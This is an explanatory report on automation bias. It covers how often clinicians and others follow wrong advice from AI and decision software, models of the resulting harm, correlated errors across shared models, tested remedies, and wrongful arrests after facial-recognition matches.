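The probability that an output is wrong and injures someone comes from repeatedly applying the rule for two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A). A wrong output injures someone only if a person sees it and follows it, the resulting act is one that would do harm, and nobody puts things right in time. Each factor is conditional on all those before it, so P(followed) is the share followed among outputs that were wrong and that someone saw. Multiplying the overall probability by the number of cases gives the average number of harms.

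In an example with invented numbers, the hospital's software scores 10,000 patients a year and wrongly marks 2 per cent of them red. Staff see 90 per cent of these false alarms and start antibiotics in 60 per cent of the cases they see. One course in ten would injure the patient if it ran its full length. Half the time, a laboratory result comes back clear and the doctor stops the drug before it does damage.

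10,000 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.4 harms a year

Now the vendor halves the error rate to 1 per cent. The staff notice the improvement, trust the software more, and follow 90 per cent of the wrong alarms they see, up from 60 per cent.

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.05 harms a year

| | Wrong | Seen | Followed | Would injure | Not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 200 | 180 | 108 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
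| New version | 100 | 90 | 81 | 8.1 | 4.05 |

Errors fall by half, but harm falls by only a quarter. If the staff had started out sceptical and followed only 40 per cent of wrong alarms, the old version would have caused 3.6 harms a year, and the better software would have raised that to 4.05. Trust can also affect how often doctors reverse a harmful course in time. If they grow so sure of the red names that they reverse only 30 per cent, the new version causes 5.67 harms a year, slightly more than the old one did with twice as many errors.

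The formula is exact if every factor is conditional on the earlier ones, but people who measure the factors separately usually lose that conditioning. Suppose half of the 180 wrong alarms that staff see are obvious mistakes. Staff follow 30 per cent of them, and 2 per cent of the resulting treatments would injure someone. The other half look convincing because those patients are ill with something else. Staff follow 90 per cent of these, and 18 per cent of the treatments would injure someone, partly by delaying the right treatment. The averages across the two halves are still 60 per cent and 10 per cent. But most of the patients who get treated come from the convincing half, so the true figure is 7.6 harms a year, rather than the 5.4 an auditor would report after multiplying the averages.

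Leveson goes further in a Communications of the ACM column, arguing that engineers should stop basing confidence in safety on such estimates. Most of them assume that failures are independent and count only random hardware faults, leaving out software and human decisions. She examined hundreds of accident reports and says that in virtually every case, a risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Accident reports are a one-sided sample because they leave out systems whose assessments turned out to be right. But the objection to assuming independence still holds, and the 7.6 figure shows how it applies here. The formula is useful for finding which factor to work on, but it is weak evidence that a ward is safe.

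Missed warnings need a separate chain, because nobody can see or follow an alarm that never appeared. It starts with the infected patients, then takes the share whom the software scores low, the share of those whom the staff also overlook, and the share of those whom the delay injures. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 patients have the infection, and the software flags 300 and scores 100 low. The staff overlook 50 of the patients with low scores and 30 of the flagged patients. If a fifth of these 80 patients are seriously harmed, that makes 16 harms a year. With the 5.4 from false alarms, the total is 21.4.

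Whether 21.4 harms a year is an improvement depends on how many patients came to harm before the ward used the software. If staff used to overlook 30 per cent of infected patients, or 120 a year, then 24 came to harm each year, and the software prevents about 2.6 harms a year. If they overlooked only 20 per cent, 16 came to harm, and the software adds 5.4. A full comparison would also count the needless antibiotics that doctors prescribed without the software. IMDRF says any regulatory assessment should weigh the health benefits of medical software against its risks. Here the benefit can't be worked out from the software's accuracy alone, because the same program reduces harm in one hospital and increases it in the other.

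### One model in a hundred hospitals

When a hundred hospitals use the same model, they all get the same score from the same inputs. A heart rate of 82 and a temperature of 38 °C produce 6 per cent in every one of them. The model has no input for the blood-pressure drug, so a patient like the woman in bed 12 gets the same low score at every hospital. IMDRF notes that a manufacturer may send one update to every installation in a country, in which case a new fault could reach them all at once.

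Correlation does not change the average in the formula, because averages add up whether or not the cases are linked. It changes the spread. Suppose each of n hospitals has a probability p of a serious fault this year, and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the number of hospitals affected is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If each of a hundred hospitals has a 2 per cent chance of having the fault in a given year (p = 0.02), an average of two will have it. If they all use unrelated software, the correlation ρ is 0, the standard deviation is 1.4, and the chance that more than ten have the fault is below one in 100,000. If they share one model and the fault lies in the model, ρ is 1, and there is a 2 per cent chance that all hundred have it in the same year. Even a ρ of 0.1 raises the standard deviation from 1.4 to 4.6.

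Shared software also removes the second chance a person has when organisations decide separately. Suppose two employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Both reject her in 4 per cent of cases. If they switch to one program that wrongly rejects her only 10 per cent of the time, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but both reject her in 10 per cent of cases. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove a related and more surprising result. When many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even without an unusual shock, and even though the algorithm is more accurate for any one of them alone.

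In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani (2022) tested whether shared components make the same people lose out everywhere. On standard datasets for studying fairness, sharing training data reliably had that effect, and it was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results that depended heavily on how developers adapted it. Two hospitals that tune one model differently may therefore regain some independence in their errors. A shared system can also help applicants find viable matches, but it makes outcomes much less predictable for those at high risk, according to work by Peng and Garg on matching applicants to places, cited in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

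For language models, the evidence suggests that buying a second program from another vendor would restore less independence than a hospital might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often gave the same wrong answer. Two models with no publicly stated connection agreed on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so waiting for better models may not solve the problem.

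*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. If each question had three wrong options and the models chose among them at random, two would agree about a third of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one of the fifteen had the right answer.

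*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies. The correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research, so the large gap is only approximate. Part of any such correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising result makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

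These studies are about language models answering questions, and a score based on heart rate and temperature may behave differently, but they still give a reason to doubt that a second program provides independent information. A nurse who looks at the patient is a better check, because her mistakes have different causes from the software's. That protection shrinks as she follows more of the scores. If every nurse followed every score, a fault in the model would reach the patients in all hundred hospitals unchanged.

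A shared fault has the advantage of repeating. Three overlooked patients in one hospital look like bad luck, but three hundred across the country, all on the same drug, look like a defect that one correction could fix everywhere. The pattern appears only if someone collects the reports. The correction also has to reach the installed copies, and IMDRF warns that where and how software is installed affects how quickly a manufacturer can trace them and switch off a faulty version.

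## How often do people catch the software's mistakes?

In recent experiments, wrong advice from software misled people in between a tenth and four-fifths of cases. The rates vary partly because the people and tasks differed, and partly because researchers counted cases differently.

### Following, missing and ignoring

Automation bias has two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when a doctor starts antibiotics because a patient's name is red, although the patient feels well and yesterday's blood test was clear. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the automation gives no warning, as happened with the nurse when the woman in bed 12 scored 6 per cent. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces the distinction to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis of how people use and misuse automation.

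*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* adds that a clinician who makes an error of commission already has information that contradicts the software's advice. But telling a nurse to be more vigilant won't help if she has nothing to check the software's score against.

The opposite error is to ignore good advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or a related bias in ten of them. It also found clinicians who dismissed alerts, and clinicians whose trust collapsed after they saw the software make a mistake, even though it was performing as well as they should have expected. A hospital could eliminate automation bias by teaching staff to distrust every score, but that would make the software pointless, so useful experiments measure both errors.

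Most of the experiments below test errors of commission, because it is easier to show people a wrong answer than to find out what they would have noticed without one. There has been less research on errors of omission, like the one that injured the woman in bed 12.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) reports a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

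Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave the group with error-free advice an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice 73.3 per cent. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' top diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

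Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases without errors, it scored about 28 points lower than the first on the other three. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave participants seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A puzzle of this type might ask how much a scarf costs if a coat and the scarf cost £110 together and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Many people answer £10, but the correct answer is £5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask an assistant built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification.

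People who had the assistant asked it about slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People working alone solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to be right and 31.5 per cent when it was set to be wrong, including puzzles they didn't ask about. They rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, against 65 per cent for people working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

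The 79.8 per cent figure overstates how much harm the assistant caused. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the assistant gave the wrong answer that already tempts people, so some of those who "followed" it would have given that answer without it. The drop in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, about 14 points, is a better measure of the harm.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, tested 59 nurses and 9 physicians. Each participant read 21 invented cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and had to accept or reject each recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting them less than the correct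 ones, and rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones. The participants came from a paid survey panel, and nobody verified their licences, so this is weak evidence about nurses in particular.

Morey, Rayo and Woods, in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, ran the experiment closest to the hospital example. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten historical patient cases, some with software that predicted emergencies. Participants did well if they were more concerned about the patients who were heading for an emergency than about the others. According to the team's article in AI Frontiers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without the software when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they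 were most misleading. On a measure like this, a fall of 100 per cent means that people can't tell the two kinds of patient apart, and a larger fall means that they worry more about the patients who aren't heading for an emergency.

Specialists resisted the software's mistakes better in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built CORA, a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links to its sources. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries, who first answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and could change their own. Physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of the 48 cases (35 per cent) where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

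The lowest figure comes from *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which tested software for reading lung tissue in a randomised trial. It counts 12 cases of harm from adopting the software's wrong output among 5,264 observations, or 0.2 per cent. But the software was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so adopting its output caused harm in 10 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

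| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | How often wrong advice prevailed | Counted among |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half | 80% | Puzzles where the person asked and got a wrong answer |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 52% | 50% | All wrong recommendations |
| Chanda and colleagues | About one in eight | 35% | Cases where the physician was right at first |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* | 2% | 10% | All wrong outputs, counting only those that did harm |

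The table does not establish that people catch more errors when errors are rare, because the bottom two rows also have the most expert participants, who were doing their own kind of work, and the rows count different things.

The choice of denominator can make the same result look alarming or trivial. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25 per cent, and then saw the software's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one, which the paper reports as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The 560 include every assessment where the software was right, so this rate doesn't measure how often the experts accepted wrong advice and isn't comparable with the figures in the table. The experts also changed 29 wrong judgements to correct ones, so their changes did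 slightly more harm than good.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced graded 82.3 and 45.5 per cent correctly. The study compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap comes from the help that right suggestions gave.

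### Why wrong advice gets through

Workload is one plausible reason people miss the software's mistakes. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which explained over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military as a problem of attention. People have limited attention, so it is natural to give less of it to a task that the automation usually handles well.

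In two studies, time pressure made people's answers less accurate but did not measurably increase how often they followed the software's mistakes. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest as long as they liked. Those in a hurry followed 72.3 per cent of the wrong answers they got, and those without a limit followed 74.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But hurried people who rejected a wrong answer were less likely to find the right one. Across all three experiments, people overrode the assistant and answered correctly in about a fifth of the cases where it gave them a wrong answer. Under time pressure, they did so in 6 per cent. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure left the rate of wrong switches at about 7 per cent, but the experts' estimates ended up further from the truth.

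Giving hospital nurses more time may therefore help those who already doubt a score make better decisions, without leading many more nurses to doubt it.

Trust built on past accuracy is another likely cause. Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct to make it credible. Choudhury and colleagues started with four correct recommendations, and found that people who trusted one recommendation tended to trust the next. In Shaw and Nave, people who said they trusted AI more were much more likely to follow a wrong answer. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, though, so their trust may have been partly a result of following the assistant.

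This cause is hard to address because a good record is a sensible reason to trust something. A nurse who has seen the infection score prove right for 200 patients should trust it more. But she can't learn from those cases that the score fails for patients on one blood-pressure drug, unless some of the 200 were taking it.

Anchoring means that the first number a person sees pulls later estimates towards it. A pathologist who would have estimated 20 per cent tumour cells on her own might settle on 35 after seeing the software's figure of 50. She has rejected the software's answer, but it has still made her estimate wrong and pushed it over the 25 per cent threshold. Anchoring probably contributed to the mammogram results too, but that experiment can't separate its effect from that of trust.

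The clearest evidence is about what people can check the advice against. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians to judge whether each of CORA's sources supported its answer. When CORA was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign misleading sources at random, so the second group of questions may have been harder. The result still makes sense, because CORA had selected the sources itself. A physician who checked them was not getting independent evidence, although it must have felt like checking. The grid operator's simulator has the same weakness if its data leaves out the same repair.

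Language models may also mislead people because fluent, assured prose can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but identified no studies that tested it directly.

### Why people with software often do better anyway

Overall, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with CORA in the 736 decisions that Chanda and colleagues recorded. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. No comparison group answered the questions a second time without CORA, so a little of the gain may come from reconsidering the answers.

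A gain like this is compatible with poor error-catching, because advice changes a result only when the person and the software disagree about the right answer:

change in accuracy = P(person wrong, software right) × P(person adopts the advice) − P(person right, software wrong) × P(person gives up their own answer)

Here each P(… , …) is a share of all cases, and the other two terms are shares of the cases where that disagreement occurs. CORA was right and the physician wrong in 171 cases, and physicians adopted the right answer in 110 of them. CORA was wrong and the physician right in only 48 cases, and physicians gave up their answer in 17 of them, for a net gain of 93 right answers. Six other right answers became wrong even though CORA had been right, so the final gain was 87, which is the 11.8 points. Physicians failed to resist about a third of the errors that could mislead them, but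 cases where CORA could correct them were more than three times as common.

The formula also gives the error rate at which the software stops helping. Suppose a doctor is right 70 per cent of the time alone. She adopts good advice in 64 per cent of the cases where she needs it, and gives up her answer in 35 per cent of the cases where she is right and the software is wrong. If the software's errors are unrelated to hers, gains and losses cancel when it is wrong about 44 per cent of the time. For a doctor who is right 90 per cent of the time alone, they cancel at about 17 per cent. The same program can therefore help a junior doctor and harm a senior one, even if both follow it equally often.

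Even the puzzle experiment fits this pattern. Participants with the assistant solved 71.0 per cent of puzzles when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. The assistant was wrong half the time, so they solved about 51 per cent overall. That is still more than the 45.8 per cent that people solved alone, because people are so bad at these puzzles.

Trials of doctors in general also tend to find a benefit from AI, though not always. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors GPT-4 and others their usual resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that having GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial by Goh's group, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors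 did better with AI than with conventional resources. A meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues found an average benefit on several measures of diagnosis. The results varied by model and type of case, and there was a substantial risk that studies with unwelcome results went unpublished.

The doctor and the model together did not automatically beat the model alone in either Goh's second trial or Everett's. People who catch few of the software's errors and also reject some of its good advice can easily score lower than the software alone. That supports letting the software decide, but only if its mistakes are no worse than the doctors', and an accuracy score doesn't measure how serious mistakes are. A model that scores higher but occasionally recommends a fatal dose may be the worse choice.

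Averages can also hide harms in real use. According to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, many randomised trials show that software that marks possible growths on colonoscopy video helps doctors find more adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Doctors who use it also remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which may mean unnecessary procedures and worry without preventing any cancer. Nobody has followed patients long enough to know whether the extra findings reduce deaths.

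A hospital's average results can improve even while one group of patients keeps losing out, as the patients on the blood-pressure drug would on the ward.

### What has reduced the problem

#### Explanations

Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people see when the software's advice is wrong. In a randomised study of written cases, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians recommendations from a systematically biased model. *AI Consilium* reports that the recommendations lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy and that visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference to the nursing students' results. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found that a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the software, lowered participants' accuracy.

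Written reasoning has done better in at least one experiment. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a study in which radiologists got GPT-4's advice, including its errors, as a single diagnosis, five ranked possibilities, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a recommendation. Those who saw the reasoning did best.

The difference may arise because a reader can compare each step of the reasoning with the patient. If the reasoning depends on a fever and the patient has none, the reader can see the error. A heatmap shows only which area the software relied on, and software can rely on the right area and still reach the wrong conclusion. But physicians could also check CORA's citations, and misleading ones still did serious damage. Digital Health Insights reports research in *Nature Medicine* on skin lesions in which adding explanations to AI advice sometimes did more harm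 than good. Designers need to test explanations on wrong outputs in particular, because an explanation that makes people agree with the software more often will seem to help whenever the software is right.

#### Confidence displays

In the radiography study, accuracy rose again when participants saw the software's diagnosis along with its confidence as a percentage. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a second randomised trial by Qazi's team, is a stronger test. It gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained serious errors inserted on purpose. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating was an average from three language models of different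 families.

The doctors who saw these extras scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the real effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to nearly twice the estimate. The trial can't show which of the two additions helped. It also can't show how much damage the errors still did, because every doctor got some flawed advice.

This remedy requires three extra models for each question, and it depends on those models not making the same mistakes as the first. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial, and other models may detect such errors easily. Since language models often give the same wrong answer, all three could approve an error that the first model made on its own, which would give a doctor more reason to accept it.

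#### Deciding first

If a person commits to an answer before seeing the software's advice, the advice can't anchor that first answer, and any disagreement is obvious. Cognitive forcing is the general name for designs that make people think before they accept an output, for instance by hiding the advice for a minute or asking for a written reason.

Physicians using CORA had to think more than most interfaces require, because they answered first and then rated each source, but they still gave up their right answer in 17 of 48 cases. The study had no comparison group that skipped these steps, so nobody can say how many more they would have given up without them. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made a first estimate alone, and wrong advice still overturned some of their correct judgements. In Everett's trial, one group of doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and another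 saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but this overall improvement doesn't show which order helps doctors catch more errors.

Deciding first takes time, and for some software that defeats the purpose. The hospital's nurse would have to assess every patient before looking at the screen. She would probably have found the woman in bed 12 that way, but the hospital bought the score so she wouldn't have to go round every bed. The method suits a radiologist, who has to look at every x-ray anyway.

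#### Rewards and feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of the 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them at once whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. This is one of the largest effects any remedy has had in these experiments.

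The improvement is less impressive when compared with accuracy on the one puzzle each participant solved without the assistant. Payment and feedback raised accuracy on that puzzle from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, and on puzzles with a faulty assistant from 30.7 to 45.5 per cent. Payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but the faulty assistant still lowered paid participants' accuracy by about 19 points, compared with about 12 for unpaid ones.

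Instant feedback is also hard to arrange. A nurse may not learn for days whether a patient had the infection, and she may never learn if nobody tests the patient. Even when people get instant feedback, they may still miss mistakes. Choudhury and colleagues gave participants points and told them after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, but the participants still accepted half of the wrong recommendations.

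#### Training and experience

The doctors in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of training on language models, so such training is not enough protection. It may still have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

There is better evidence that professional experience helps people catch the software's mistakes. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study did more than twice as well as beginners when the software's suggestion was wrong, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small simulation in breast imaging, also found that radiologists with more training had much lower odds of automation bias. Knowing enough medicine to see that the software's answer is wrong may be more useful than knowing how the software works, but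 medical knowledge takes years to acquire and costs far more than a 20-hour course.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review about severe infections, recommends that staff practise on simulated cases with deliberate errors, and that they stop to reconsider whenever the software disagrees with what they see at the bedside. These suggestions are sensible but untested. Stopping to reconsider also doesn't help patients whom nobody has examined.

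### Loss of skill

All the remedies depend on people who can still do the job without the software, and regular use may weaken that ability. In a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, after doctors had routinely used software that marks possible growths during colonoscopies, they found adenomas less often in examinations without it. Shaw and Nave cite the study as a sign that repeatedly deferring to software can erode unaided performance.

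The study was observational. The researchers compared results from ordinary practice and did not assign doctors to use or avoid the software, so the drop could have other causes. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Once a clinic has the software, doctors may also choose to work without it mainly in certain kinds of cases. Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may have become less attentive without losing any skill, in which case a reminder might fix it. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* rightly says only that the evidence suggests such a decline may occur.

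By contrast, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the records of six doctors and concluded that those who had trained with the software performed better in their later, independent examinations. With only six doctors, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. But both findings could be true. A beginner may learn what flat, pale growths look like because the software keeps pointing them out, while an expert who already knows may search less carefully.

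A convincing test of whether people lose skill by using the software would randomly assign experienced doctors to work with or without it for several months, and then have all of them work without it. Until researchers have good results from such tests, hospitals should be careful with the common method of judging the software by comparing the same staff with and without it. If staff have lost skill, they will do worse without the software, and it will seem more valuable than it was when the hospital bought it.

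## What harm has been traced to such software in use?

Outside experiments, people have been jailed after someone followed wrong advice from software. The clearest records of harm from advisory software come from police work, because an arrest comes with a date, a warrant and sometimes a lawsuit. Many medical studies have found poor predictions, but few injuries to patients have been traced to one.

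### Arrests after a face search

In a retrospective face search, police use software to compare a picture of a suspect, perhaps from a shop's camera, with stored photographs of known people. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, explains that the software lists the most similar images, and an operator checks them before passing a match to the investigating officers.

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody after a facial-recognition search. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to take money from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. An investigator in neighbouring West Fargo searched with the photograph on one of the fake cards, and Clearview AI's software returned Lipps's social-media photograph as a possible lead, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks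 $10 million*. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, received the lead and sought a warrant for Lipps's arrest.

US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. By her own account, she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before she was transferred to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Her lawyer there produced bank records supporting her claim that she had been in Tennessee during the thefts, and prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. She says in her lawsuit that she lost her home, her car and her belongings in the meantime.

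Bank records were the obvious thing to check, and the lawsuit alleges that the Fargo police never did. Dave Zibolski, the police chief at the time, admitted a different mistake. His detectives had assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance photographs of the woman at the bank, when it had used only the fake card. As he explained in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother sues Fargo after being held in jail for 6 months*, the face on a fake card need not belong to the person carrying it. Even a perfect match to that photograph would not have identified the thief. The lawsuit also claims that a West Fargo investigator looked at the same lead and declined to seek a warrant. If so, the same output led to an arrest by only one of the two departments.

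No court has yet ruled on any of this. The city denies that Heck presented the match as a positive identification or failed to investigate further, and maintains that investigators used other methods alongside the search, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. It admits that the department had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training. Gulf News reports that part of the detention in Tennessee also involved unrelated probation violations, so the match may not account for all of her time in custody.

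Kimberlee Williams lost six months and her job because of a face recognition lead that passed through several people. Yu and Wessler describe her case in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has taken it up. A bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran a face search and sent back the name of Williams, who lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. The investigator told police in one Maryland county that the name came from face recognition software, but told two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first investigation. Detectives in those two counties could not have known from the message how weak the evidence was.

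The detectives did compare photographs of Williams and the fraudster, and thought the two looked alike. That comparison was worth much less than it must have seemed. A face database in Florida holds about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving-licence photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. Suppose, to invent a rate, that the software finds one stranger's photograph in a million a close match for a given suspect:

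40,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 40 close matches

The search returns those 40 strangers whether or not the culprit is in the database. A detective who looks at one of them will see a resemblance, because the software selected the photograph for it. Witnesses have the same difficulty. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which police went straight from the search to a photo line-up, where the software's candidate appeared among people who looked less like the culprit. The independent information has to come from something other than the face, such as a phone record or a fingerprint.

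In other cases, the contradicting evidence was obvious. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not pregnant. New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. New Jersey police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed away from Nijeer Parks. These are errors of commission much like those in the experiments. A legal settlement now bars Detroit officers from requesting a warrant based only on a face-search lead and a photo line-up.

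Counts of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States vary by source. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine documented cases as of March 2026 in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April, most of them arrests of Black people. The ACLU counted 15 by June in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*.

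The ACLU's list of fourteen omits Kylese Perryman, although the ACLU sued on his behalf. Police near Minneapolis held him for five days over a carjacking and a robbery in 2021. According to Minnesota Lawyer's *ACLU files suit over detention following faulty identification* (2023), the county first blamed the software, but also stated that its analysts had tried a face search and found the images too unclear to proceed. A detective then identified Perryman from booking photographs. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the software played any part.

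A correct match can also lead police to arrest the wrong person. A sex offender near Jacksonville, Florida, used two photographs from a supermarket manager's Facebook page on a dating app. Police ran the photographs through the software, which correctly identified the manager, and arrested him. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, one of them an infant. Police had taken the match to mean that he had sent the pictures, a mistake they could still have made with a more accurate program.

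### What inspectors found in Britain

British police make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year. HMICFRS, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published a report on them in November 2026 with 16 recommendations. In its press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, HMICFRS calls the searches a valuable tool when officers use them appropriately, but warns that more must be done to reduce the risk of wrongful arrest.

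Inspectors found a small number of cases in which over-reliance on facial recognition software led to "inappropriate investigative action", a phrase that could cover anything from an unnecessary visit to an arrest. According to the inspectors' report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, this happened because some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and needs further enquiries. Experienced investigators generally knew this, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that less experienced ones were more likely to request a search. A match is not legal evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this.

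In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, found that the facial recognition algorithm in the national police database returned more false matches for some demographic groups at the setting then in use. Police leaders raised the similarity a face needed to count as a match, which reduced both false and correct matches. Officers complained, and within the month the leaders lowered the setting again. The hospital faces the same trade-off when it chooses the level at which a name turns red.

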